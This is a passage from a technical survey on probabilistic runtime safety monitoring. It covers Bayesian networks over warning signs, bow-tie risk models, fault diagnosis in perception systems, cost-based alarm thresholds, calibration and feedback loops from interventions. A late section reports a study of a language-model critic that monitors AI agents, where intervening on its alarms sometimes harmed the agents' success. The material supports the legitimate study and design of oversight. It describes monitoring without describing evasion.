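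The coarse versions are closer to a fair test because the interval learner's states are wrong there too. It still did better than the regression, but regression is a weak baseline, and the study didn't include a random forest or a modern forecasting network. Studies of prediction without a model lack the comparison too. Zolfagharian and colleagues left out monitors based on filtering or model checking, arguing that these need detailed models of the environment that are often unavailable, and Sharifi and colleagues compared forecasting networks only with one another. A convincing test would use a detailed simulator that wasn't designed as a Markov model, and would give both kinds of monitor the same recordings, including the true states.

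Until someone compares the two approaches directly, the choice between them depends mostly on what the engineer has. An interval model seems the better choice if the engineer knows which variables matter and has a simulator that shows the true states and can start from any of them, especially when dangerous states are rare. If the engineer has only logs of observations and the outcome of each run, a predictor is easier to train, provided the logs contain a few hundred violations. SMARLA had between 215 and 279 unsafe runs for each task, and even that was too few for the motorway task.

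A model is also easier to reuse. If the operator extends the horizon from three steps to ten, or adds a second forbidden zone that the model's states already distinguish, the engineer can recompute the risks from the same transition table. A predictor trained for the original horizon and forbidden zone needs new labels and retraining.

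## Combining evidence about components in a Bayesian network

So far, the delivery robot's monitor has used only one kind of evidence, the proximity signal. Real robots produce many other warning signs, most of which concern only one component each. For example, a detector for unfamiliar camera images can show that the vision system may be failing, but not how likely the robot is to enter a pedestrian zone as a result. A Bayesian network links the warning signs to the violation through a variable for the component's condition.

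### From a warning sign to a violation

Suppose that a neural network reads the robot's camera images, and that a *perception fault* means its output is wrong enough to mislead the steering. There are two warning signs. A novelty detector fires when an image looks unlike the training images, and a consistency check reports when the camera and a laser scanner disagree about the obstacles ahead. Arrows lead from the fault to both signs and to the violation. The fault has a prior probability of 0.02, and the other numbers, also invented, are:

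| Event | Probability with a fault | Probability without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector fires | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Sensors disagree | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Violation within the horizon | 0.3 | 0.001 |

Before any sign appears, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.7 per cent. When the detector fires, Bayes' rule gives

P(fault | detector fires) = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065 = 0.25

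If the sensors also disagree, the monitor multiplies the two terms by 0.7 and 0.1 and divides again, which gives 0.0112 ÷ 0.0161 = 0.70. This is the weighting step of filtering, applied to one moment. The risk follows from the fault probability:

| Evidence | Fault probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| Detector fires | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| Detector fires, sensors disagree | 0.70 | 21% |
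| Detector fires, sensors agree | 0.10 | 3.0% |

Neither sign is strong evidence alone. Three quarters of the detector's alarms are false, because faults are rare.

### When fog causes both signs

Multiplying the probabilities of the two signs assumes that they are independent once we know whether there is a fault. Fog breaks this assumption. It makes images look unfamiliar, and it scatters the laser light, so the scanner reports obstacles that the camera does not. Suppose there is fog 10 per cent of the time, and that without a fault the signs appear with these probabilities:

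| Sign | In fog | In clear air | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector fires | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sensors disagree | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The averages equal the original figures, so an engineer who checked each sign separately against the logs would find nothing wrong. But both signs now appear together in 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.3 per cent of fault-free moments, compared with 0.5 per cent in the original network. When both appear, the original network counts the fog as two separate pieces of evidence for a fault, so it gives a fault probability of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.33, and a risk of 21 per cent instead of 10.

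Adding a fog node with arrows to both signs corrects the calculation and lets the monitor use a visibility sensor. In clear air, the two signs together raise the fault probability to 0.96 and the risk to 29 per cent, but in fog they raise them only to 0.05 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

The low figure in fog assumes that fog does not cause faults, which is doubtful for a camera. If 11 per cent of foggy moments involve a fault, the risk after both signs is 7.1 per cent, and the network also needs an arrow from fog to the fault.

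An engineer who can't identify the shared cause can draw an arrow from one sign to the other. In the logs of fault-free runs, the sensors would disagree 46 per cent of the time when the detector has fired. Using that figure instead of the 10 per cent disagreement rate gives the correct average risk, which also happens to be 10 per cent, but the monitor still can't tell foggy moments from clear ones. To find the problem in the first place, the engineer has to count how often the signs occur together in fault-free runs.

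### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an early Bayesian network of this kind, which monitored a simulated unmanned aircraft as it taxied along a runway. A neural network of about 100 layers used images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steered by these estimates. The constraint was that the aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, and the paper reports the probability of meeting it.

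Their monitor is a dynamic Bayesian network with five variables per time step:

| Variable | Observed | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| True distance from the centreline | No | 9 intervals, 7 of them within 2 m |
| Estimated distance | Yes | 6 intervals |
| Estimated heading error | Yes | 3 intervals, divided at −3° and 3° |
| Outlier flag for the image | Yes | Yes or no |
| Camera image | Yes | A list of pixel values |

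The true distance depends on its own previous value, because the aircraft has inertia, and on the previous two estimates, because the controller used them to steer. The network therefore doesn't need a separate node for the controller. The current image and the outlier flag also have arrows to the true distance. When the flag is raised, the network gives the image little weight as evidence of the aircraft's position.

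Asaadi and colleagues obtained the probabilities from about 37,000 simulated images with known true distances. For the links across time, they started with a uniform probability table and adjusted it to the simulation data. The table has 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations of parent values and 1,296 free parameters. They trained 280 decision trees to relate an image to the true distance. Together, the trees assign a probability to each of the nine distance intervals. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes was too slow for images.

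The monitor computes the probability of a current violation by adding the probabilities of the two outer intervals. To forecast, it *unrolls* the network, which means it adds copies of the time step without new observations. Six steps of 0.33 seconds cover about two seconds. The researchers chose this period based on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The forecast should become less certain with each step.

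Each forecast figure is the probability of being outside the limit *at* that step, which can be lower than the probability of going outside it at any point in the period. Making the outer intervals absorbing in the forecast would correct this, because trajectories that left the limit would still be counted if they later returned.

The monitor declares a violation when the probability of one reaches 30 per cent, a threshold that the researchers set with their industrial partners. They see it as a benefit that the network returns a uniform distribution when its inputs are unlike the simulation data. But a uniform distribution over nine intervals gives the outer two a total of only 22 per cent, so the monitor could fail to declare a violation when the network's output contains no information about the aircraft's position.

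For the test, the researchers compared the monitor with a simple rule that uses only the vision network's estimated distance. Two versions of the vision network, trained under different conditions, taxied in conditions that neither they nor the monitor had seen. The table gives the share of violations caught and the share of safe situations wrongly declared violations:

| Vision network trained on | Test conditions | Estimate alone | Bayesian network |
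|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 15% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 17% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 13% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 0% | 99% / 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 0% | 80% / 2% |

The improvement is largest under the overcast midday sky, where the vision network almost never detected that the aircraft had strayed. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the network's estimates were biased in those conditions, and say they are cautiously optimistic about their model.

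It is unclear how much the graph contributed, because the decision trees are in effect a second vision system, trained on the true distances. Testing the trees alone would have shown whether the graph's links across time added anything. The comparison also covers only the aircraft's present position, and the two-second forecast, which would give an operator time to act, was not tested separately.

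### Bow-tie diagrams with changing probabilities

Safety engineers often draw a *bow-tie diagram* to show how everyday events can lead to accidents. Threats are on the left, a loss of control called the *top event* is in the middle, and consequences are on the right. *Barriers* along the paths can stop the progression. Engineers usually draw the diagram once, before the system is in use. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021) instead makes the threat rates and the barriers' chances of success depend on the system's current state, which includes known failures, conditions such as rain, and the outputs of other monitors.

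For a state s, the calculation is:

rate of top event = sum over threats of [rate of threat in s × P(its barriers all fail in s)]

rate of collision = rate of top event × P(recovery barriers all fail in s)

The main example is a simulated car steered by a learned controller that uses a camera. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path, and the top event is the car approaching one of them at an unsafe speed. The learned controller is the barrier against both threats, and radar-based emergency braking is the recovery barrier.

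Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets 1.5 threats a minute, the controller fails to handle 20 per cent of them, and the brake fails in 10 per cent of those cases. The collision rate is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03 per minute. If mud on a camera raises the controller's failure probability to 0.6 and heavy rain raises the brake's to 0.3, the collision rate rises to 0.27 per minute. The probability of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−rate × t), so over one minute it rises from 3 to 24 per cent. This assumes that conditions stay the same, and Hartsell and colleagues leave forecasting changes to future work.

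The controller's success depends on seven monitor outputs. Each of three cameras has a blur detector and an occlusion detector, and a novelty detector flags unfamiliar scenes. To estimate how these outputs affect success, the researchers simulated 300 scenes in which the only threat was a vehicle in the car's path. They applied additive smoothing to the yes-or-no outputs by adding 1 to every count, and fitted a curve to the novelty detector's continuous output. They used the same probabilities for pedestrians as for vehicles.

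The test covered 608 simulated runs in varied weather, some with artificial blur, occlusion or brightness. They averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. Predicting that rate for every run gave a log-likelihood of −740.7, and ReSonAte's changing predictions gave −709.8. The difference of 30.9, which the paper calls a likelihood ratio, means the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing predictions, an average improvement of about 5 per cent per run. The comparison favoured the fixed prediction, because its value was calculated from the test runs. ReSonAte tended to overestimate the rate when it predicted more than one collision per minute.

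The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the processing time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The estimated collision probability rose to 0.25 when a thruster lost power, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers were still checking these estimates against larger numbers of runs.

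ReSonAte relies on two independence assumptions. It multiplies the failure probabilities of successive barriers, which is correct only if no shared cause is missing from the state. In the car example, rain affects the emergency brake directly, while the controller's success depends only on the monitor outputs. If rain also impairs the controller in a way these monitors miss, the product will underestimate how often both barriers fail together.

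ReSonAte also estimates the effect of each monitor output separately and then combines the effects as if the outputs were independent. With n outputs s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

P(success | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(success | s₁) × … × P(success | sₙ) ÷ P(success)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose that a barrier succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall, and 90 per cent of the time when any given one of two cameras is clear. If both are clear, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.16, which can't be a probability. Clear readings from the two cameras must tend to occur together, but the formula assumes that they are independent. That assumption is likely to fail on the road, because real rain would blur all three of the car's cameras at once.

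### Confidence in the assumptions of a safety argument

Engineers often use an *assurance case*, a structured argument supported by evidence, to document why a system is safe enough. Hartsell and colleagues propose withdrawing a claim in the argument when the estimated risk gets too high. A monitor can also start from the argument's assumptions and compute how much confidence remains in the argument's conclusion.

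Suppose engineers have proved that the delivery robot can't enter a pedestrian zone as long as its position error stays below half a metre and it can brake within one metre. Separate monitors give these assumptions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If nothing is known about their dependence, that probability lies between 0.85 and 0.90. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the two failure probabilities, and the upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities given by the monitors.

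A violation requires at least one broken assumption, so the risk is at most 15 per cent if the proof is correct and the monitors' probabilities are accurate. The actual risk may be much lower, because a robot with poor brakes usually does not need to brake near a zone. If one in ten periods with a broken assumption leads to a violation, the risk is at most 1.5 per cent.

When assumptions share a cause of failure, multiplying their probabilities gives a cautious estimate, whereas for barriers it gives one that is too optimistic. If a wet street both disturbs the positioning and weakens the brakes, the assumptions tend to fail together, so the probability that they hold together is higher than the product, 0.855. Two barriers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would both fail 1 per cent of the time if independent, but up to 10 per cent of the time if the same cause can make both fail.

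Arguments that rely on more assumptions give weaker guarantees. With ten assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60 and the lower bound is only 0.50. Engineers would do better to model the few shared causes that matter than to rely on the bounds.

### Finding the faulty component

When a camera and a laser scanner disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) combines many such comparisons in a *diagnostic graph*. The graph has one node for each way a component or its output can fail, linked to the tests that could reveal that failure. The probabilistic version is a factor graph, a kind of undirected graphical model.

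Each test has a probability of detecting each fault it covers and a probability of raising a false alarm about that fault. The *noisy-OR* model multiplies the chances that each fault fails to trigger the test. If a comparison detects a camera or scanner fault with probability 0.9 and has a false-alarm probability of 0.05 for each, it passes with these probabilities:

- no fault: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90
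- one fault: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- both faults: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The last figure can be badly wrong. If the camera and the scanner miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer another model, in which a test can either pass or fail when every component is faulty.

They tested the method on Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a driving simulator. The graph covered obstacle detection by camera, laser scanner and radar, and the module that merges their results. Each of the four outputs could miss an obstacle or report a nonexistent one, misplace an obstacle by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify one. Each module could also have one further fault, for a total of 16. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs every 0.3 seconds. An algorithm then searched for the most probable combination of faults,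 using parameters learned from 1,320 labelled examples.

The factor graph got 93.3 per cent of the individual fault labels right. A simple rule that attributes faults to the less reliable sensor, using a ranking set in advance, got 92.4 per cent right. Linking successive moments raised the graph's accuracy only to 93.6 per cent. These figures are high partly because most of the 16 faults are absent most of the time. Without links across time, the graph found 67 per cent of the faults that were present, and 85 per cent of the faults it reported were real. The random split could also put one moment in the training data and another, 0.3 seconds away, in the test data, so accuracy on a new drive may be lower.

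For the simpler question of whether anything was wrong, the rule of reporting a fault whenever any test failed was correct in 89.1 per cent of 165 test cases. The factor graph scored 88.5 per cent when judged on outputs, a difference of one case, and 64.8 per cent when judged on modules. It sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm, which is sensible when locating a fault but can delay a warning. An operator can therefore use the simple rule to decide when to stop the car and the graph to find the component to repair.

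The same study computes how many simultaneous faults the tests can always identify correctly. The number is five if every test fails exactly when a fault is present, three if a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, and zero if a test may pass whenever *any* fault is present. Like the probabilities, this guarantee therefore depends on how the tests behave when components fail together, which is unknown.

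To estimate the risk of a collision, a monitor would still need the probability that, for example, a missed pedestrian leads to one. The last row of the robot's fault table supplies this probability.

### Feeding machine-learning failures into runtime networks

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty detector to a Bayesian network for vehicle platoons, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven leader. A neural network classifies speed-limit signs. The detector, based on a method called SafeML, compares the distribution of pixel values in a new image with that in training images of the predicted sign. It flags the image if the difference in any colour channel would be very unlikely by chance (a p-value of 0.01 or less).

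The flag enters the Bayesian network along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor readings. The output is a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", which calls for a fallback to a simpler form of cruise control. With safe distances and good sensors, the results were:

| Image flagged | Speed compared with the limit read from the sign | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
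|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not above | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| No | Above | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| Yes | Not above | 2% | 13% | 54% |
| Yes | Above | 3% | 18% | 42% |

Without the detector, a vehicle that misreads a 30 km/h sign as a higher limit can drive at 80 km/h while "fully safe" remains the most probable state. When the detector flags the image, the fallback state becomes the most probable. But the sign reader was correct in two of the eight flagged examples.

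Only two inputs varied in the tests, so the network could produce only these four sets of probabilities. The probabilities follow from the network's tables, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't explain how they set those tables. They also don't compare the 54 per cent with how often flagged images actually led to danger. The study concentrated on misread signs, so the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary signs is unknown. If the detector flags many ordinary signs, the vehicles will spend much of their time in the fallback mode.

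In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive the structure of their network from a hazard analysis. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian unless the car is stationary. They first draw a *fault tree*, which breaks an accident down into the events that could cause it, then turn each event into a node and each causal link into an arrow. When an event requires several causes at once, they multiply the causes' probabilities, which again assumes that the causes are independent.

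At runtime the car supplies the weather, lighting, road type and its speed as evidence. Fog, for example, has five grades, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. Other nodes represent the quality of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the object detector's uncertainty. The system estimates this uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the neural network and measuring how much repeated predictions vary. The Bayesian network combines this evidence into a confidence score that changes with conditions.

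One of the inputs, *scenario coverage*, is the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the training data, divided by the total number of samples. This is a weaker measure than its name suggests, because a thousand nearly identical pictures of one foggy car park would score well despite covering a single situation.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather, and the network produced confidence scores as intended. They did not compare the scores with how often the detector missed pedestrians, so they demonstrated a way to build such a monitor but did not show that its scores are accurate.

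### Who sets the probabilities

Experts usually supply the initial probability tables for the self-parking car's network, so an obvious objection is that the output is only their opinion expressed as numbers. Hartsell and colleagues list reliance on experts among the known weaknesses of bow-tie diagrams. Asaadi and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure confidence in assurance cases, including some of their own, because subjective data make those measures hard to validate.

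Engineers can respond by calibrating the tables on data, using an expert's estimate as a starting point that counts as a chosen number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a violation after a perception fault at 0.3, and the engineer treats this as equivalent to 10 observed faults. If 4 of 40 simulated faults then lead to violations, the new estimate is (3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.14. The expert's estimate has less influence as more data are added.

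Calibration works best for common conditions, but the most important rows of a table often describe rare ones. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for ReSonAte by using the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scene. The paper defines a scene as high-risk if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores in the calibration data. Its two methods found such scenes in 83 and 92 per cent of samples, compared with 66 per cent for random sampling.

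If most of the extra scenes with a blurred camera also have heavy traffic, the row for "camera blurred" will overstate how often blur alone leads to trouble. The score also includes ReSonAte's own risk estimate, so the search may miss dangers to which the existing model assigns little risk. All of these studies use simulated data, so the tables can still be wrong for real roads after they are calibrated to match the simulator.

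*Sensitivity analysis* asks which numbers matter enough to deserve better data. The engineer changes one entry at a time and recomputes the result. In the original robot network, without the fog node, the risk after both warning signs was 21 per cent. Halving or doubling individual entries gives:

| Entry | Risk if halved | Risk if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a fault (0.02) | 16% | 25% |
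| Detector fires without a fault (0.05) | 25% | 16% |
| Violation given a fault (0.3) | 10% | 42% |
| Violation without a fault (0.001) | 21% | 21% |

The engineer should focus data collection on estimating the probability of a violation given a fault. A rough guess is good enough for the last entry when both signs are present. The analysis can also show whether a disagreement between experts affects the decision. At an alarm threshold of 5 per cent, every figure in the table leads to an alarm, but at 20 per cent the decision depends on which expert's numbers the engineer uses.

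Sensitivity analysis tests only the entries the network already contains. Without the fog node, the network gave a risk of 10 per cent instead of the correct 21, even though every entry in the original table was correct on its own. To find such an error, the engineer has to compare the network's predictions for *combinations* of signs with recorded runs.

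## Choosing when to raise an alarm

After one proximity signal, the delivery robot has a 12.5 per cent risk of entering a pedestrian zone within three steps. Whether the operator should stop it depends on the consequences of a stop and of a violation.

### The cost rule

Let c be the cost of intervening, L the loss from a violation and p the risk. If the intervention always works, acting costs c whatever happens, and doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when

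p > c/L

Suppose a stop costs €11 in delay, a violation costs €100, and the trip ends three steps from now, so the three-step risk covers everything that can still go wrong. The alarm threshold is then 11 per cent. The operator should let the robot continue before any signal, when the risk is 2.7 per cent, and stop it after the first signal.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned forecasts, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977, and notes that preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even when its probability is small. But if a violation by the robot cost €100,000, the threshold would be about 0.01 per cent. With a threshold that low, the robot would never leave the depot, and few monitors could estimate such a small risk.

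An intervention that works with probability q still costs c but saves only qpL on average, so the threshold rises to c/(qL). With q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.1375, and one signal is no longer enough. If c is larger than qL, no risk justifies the intervention. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a more general threshold, c/(L + c − M), where M is the total cost if the event happens despite the action. This reduces to c/(qL) when M = c + (1 − q)L.

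### Acting in time

A stop that takes k steps to take effect cannot prevent a violation during those steps, so the operator should subtract the k-step risk from the risk over the whole horizon. After one signal, the robot's risk of a violation is 12.5 per cent over the whole horizon and 4.8 per cent at the next step. If stopping takes one step, it can prevent only 12.5 − 4.8 = 7.7 per cent, which is worth €7.70 and doesn't justify spending €11. After two signals, the preventable risk is 15.9 per cent, which is worth €15.90, so the operator should stop the robot.

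The cost rule compares acting now with never acting. If the stop works immediately and the operator can also act later, there is a third choice after the first signal:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop now | €11.00 |
| Wait one step, and stop if the signal fires again | €10.45 |
| Never stop | €12.55 |

Waiting costs €4.80 for a violation at the next step, €2.18 for the chance of a second signal and a stop, and €3.47 for the remaining risk if there is no signal. This is slightly cheaper than stopping, even though the risk is above the threshold. But if the robot is about to lose radio contact, this is the operator's last chance to stop it, and the cost rule gives the right answer.

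### Lead time and false alarms

*Lead time* is the number of steps between the first alarm and the violation, and the system being monitored limits how long it can be. In the robot's model, 30 per cent of violations come one step after the robot begins to drift, so an alarm based on signs of drifting can give at most one step of warning in those cases. The share of violations that the monitor predicts early enough for the planned response is more useful than the average lead time, which can hide these cases.

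A longer horizon produces earlier alarms because it includes violations further in the future, but it also raises the computed risk for runs that will end well. Over ten steps, the risk from Nominal is 19.6 per cent, so with a threshold of 0.11 the monitor would raise an alarm at every step of every trip. Lowering the threshold also produces earlier alarms but more false ones.

Sharifi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for their taxiing aircraft, which must keep its heading within 5 degrees of the runway's direction. These are the results for their best network at a horizon of three seconds, from the median forecast to the most pessimistic one:

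| Forecast value used | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 62% | 80% |
| 95% quantile | 82% | 52% |
| 97.5% quantile | 86% | 45% |
| 99.5% quantile | 93% | 31% |

False warnings could lead to emergency stops and delayed flights. The best overall score was lower with a 12-second horizon than with a three-second one. For the other constraint, on the distance from the centreline, 92 per cent of warnings were correct even at the 99.5 per cent quantile, partly because the aircraft broke that constraint much more often.

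### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of runs end in a violation. A monitor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of these runs and in 5 per cent of the runs without a violation (its false-alarm rate). In 10,000 runs, it raises 95 correct alarms for the 100 violations and 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 runs. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct.

Detecting every violation would raise this share only to 17 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent.

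An alarm that is right 16 per cent of the time can still be worth obeying. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compares a forecast with the cheaper of two strategies that need no forecast, always acting and never acting. If a stop always works, the costs for the 10,000 runs are:

| Strategy | Stops | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 100 | €10,000 |
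| Always stop | 10,000 | 0 | €110,000 |
| Follow the monitor | 590 | 5 | €6,990 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 0 | €1,100 |

The monitor saves 34 per cent of what a perfect forecast would save. If a stop cost €20, following the monitor would cost €12,300, and the operator would do better without it. The monitor breaks even when a stop costs about €16, or 16 per cent of the loss, which is also the share of alarms that are correct.

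According to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), a forecast is most valuable when c/L equals the frequency of the event. Here the two would be equal if a stop cost €1, and the monitor would then achieve 90 per cent of the possible saving.

### Checking at every step

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, but a monitor usually checks the risk at every step. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Keeping the rate per run at 5 per cent requires a chance of about 0.05 per cent at each step.

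Successive checks are rarely independent, because a monitor's belief carries over from one step to the next and a crowd may surround the robot for some time. False alarms then come in bursts. If each burst lasts ten steps, the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step affects only about one safe run in ten. If all the checks in a run give the same result, false alarms affect 1 per cent of safe runs.

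Dependence between checks also weakens the common remedy of acting only after two alarms in a row. With independent checks, this remedy reduces the share of safe runs with a false alarm from 63 to about 1 per cent. When false alarms come in ten-step bursts, it barely helps, and in either case the warning comes one step later. Engineers should therefore measure false alarms on whole recorded runs rather than calculate them from the rate per step.

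### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the monitor is *calibrated*, meaning that when it reports a risk of 0.2, a violation follows within the horizon 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other value. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user as taking a forecast "at face value" when they compare it with c/L without knowing how reliable it is.

To check calibration, an engineer groups the moments in recorded runs by their reported risk, then compares each group's average with the share of moments that a violation followed. With invented figures:

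| Reported risk | Moments | Average reported risk | Violation followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 9,000 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5–20% | 900 | 10% | 15% |
| Above 20% | 100 | 40% | 30% |

The average gap, weighted by the number of moments, is only 0.64 percentage points because most moments are quiet. The decisions that matter fall in the middle group, where the monitor reports a risk of 10 per cent but the true figure is 15. Since the threshold is 11 per cent, the operator would let the robot continue when the true risk is too high. A monitor can therefore have a small average error and still be inaccurate near the threshold. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since a monitor that always reports the overall frequency of violations is perfectly calibrated but cannot help the operator decide when to intervene.

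Calibration is hard to check when violations are rare. If a calibrated monitor reported a risk of 30 per cent at only 20 moments, violations would follow between 2 and 10 of them in about 95 per cent of such samples. Twenty moments are therefore too few to distinguish a true risk of 15 per cent from one of 45 per cent. Moments from the same run also tend to share an outcome, so 20 moments from four runs provide little more information than four independent ones.

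Using held-out data to correct a monitor's probabilities helps, but often only partly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the *critic*, to predict whether a language-model agent would fail its task. They then rescaled the critic's scores with a single fitted number to reduce its overconfidence. The average calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.136 for one agent and from 0.355 to 0.150 for another, but hardly changed for a third, from 0.133 to 0.129.

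A cautious monitor, such as the interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues, is miscalibrated on purpose, so comparing its risk with the threshold c/L leads to more stops than c and L justify. The operator can also look at the lowest risk the intervals allow. If the lowest and highest risks are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is clear. If they are 0.1 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.11, the operator has to decide how much extra delay the caution is worth.

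### Four ways to respond

Stopping is only one possible response. The operator can also have the monitor warn the agent, ask a person, or hand control to a simple safe controller. Cairoli and colleagues give the Simplex architecture as an example of a system that switches to a failsafe mode. With L = €100 and invented costs and success rates, the responses compare as follows:

| Response | Cost | Prevents the violation | Lead time needed | Cheapest at a risk of |
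|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | €1 | 30% | Until the agent's next decision | 3.3–10% |
| Ask a person | €5 | 70% | Seconds or minutes | 10–15% |
| Switch to the safe controller | €8 | 90% | Enough for the controller to recover | 15–30% |
| Stop | €11 | 100% | Braking time | Above 30% |

The expected cost of each response is c + (1 − q)pL. The threshold between a weaker response and a stronger one is therefore the difference in c divided by the product of L and the difference in q. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) describes the same arrangement for weather warnings, with a specific protective action at each threshold. The threshold for stopping rises from 11 to 30 per cent because lower-cost responses can deal with moderate risks.

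After one signal, at 12.5 per cent, the best response is to ask a person. But Sharifi and colleagues allow at least three seconds for a person to take control of a vehicle, and a remote operator who has to look at the situation first will need longer. If nobody can answer in time, the remaining options are a warning and the safe controller. The threshold between them is 11.7 per cent, so at 12.5 per cent the monitor should switch to the safe controller.

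The lead times also depend on where the robot is. A safe controller that only follows the kerb cannot recover a robot that is already in the middle of a crowd, and stopping on a road crossing creates a new danger.

Warning a language-model agent looks nearly free, but it can make things worse. Vasudev and colleagues let their critic either add a warning to the agent's input or undo the agent's last action and let it try again. If a share p of runs would fail without intervention, the interventions rescue a share r of those and ruin a share d of the others. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so the monitor helps only if

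p > d/(r + d)

The critic distinguished failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUC of 0.94. But intervening when it raised an alarm lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, depending on the intervention. For another agent, no alarm threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 did better than not intervening. The best threshold came within three points, a gap that could be chance on 100 questions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly.

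Interventions helped a little on a simulated household benchmark where the agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the failure rate p was 0.89, above the threshold of 0.82 given by r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The estimate of d was rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention. The full test on 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents in one software framework and recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks for any other.

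Better prediction would not have changed much, because even intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail raised success on the question-answering benchmark by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but this is possible only if a failed run does no harm.

### How intervention spoils the record

If the operator stops the robot after an alarm and no violation follows, the log doesn't show whether the alarm was right, because a prevented violation and a false alarm look the same. If every stop works, even a perfect monitor's log will contain alarms and no violations.

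Hospitals have the same problem with programs that predict a patient's decline. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, so fewer of them deteriorate and the model appears to overestimate the risk, which can make it look least accurate when the treatment is most effective.

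Retraining a monitor on a log that includes operator stops can make it underestimate risk. Suppose the robot drifts at 100 recorded steps. The operator stops it at 80 of them, and 4 of the other 20 lead to a violation. An engineer who counts the stops as safe steps will estimate the probability of a violation as 0.04 instead of 0.20. The retrained monitor will raise fewer alarms, so the operator will prevent fewer violations.

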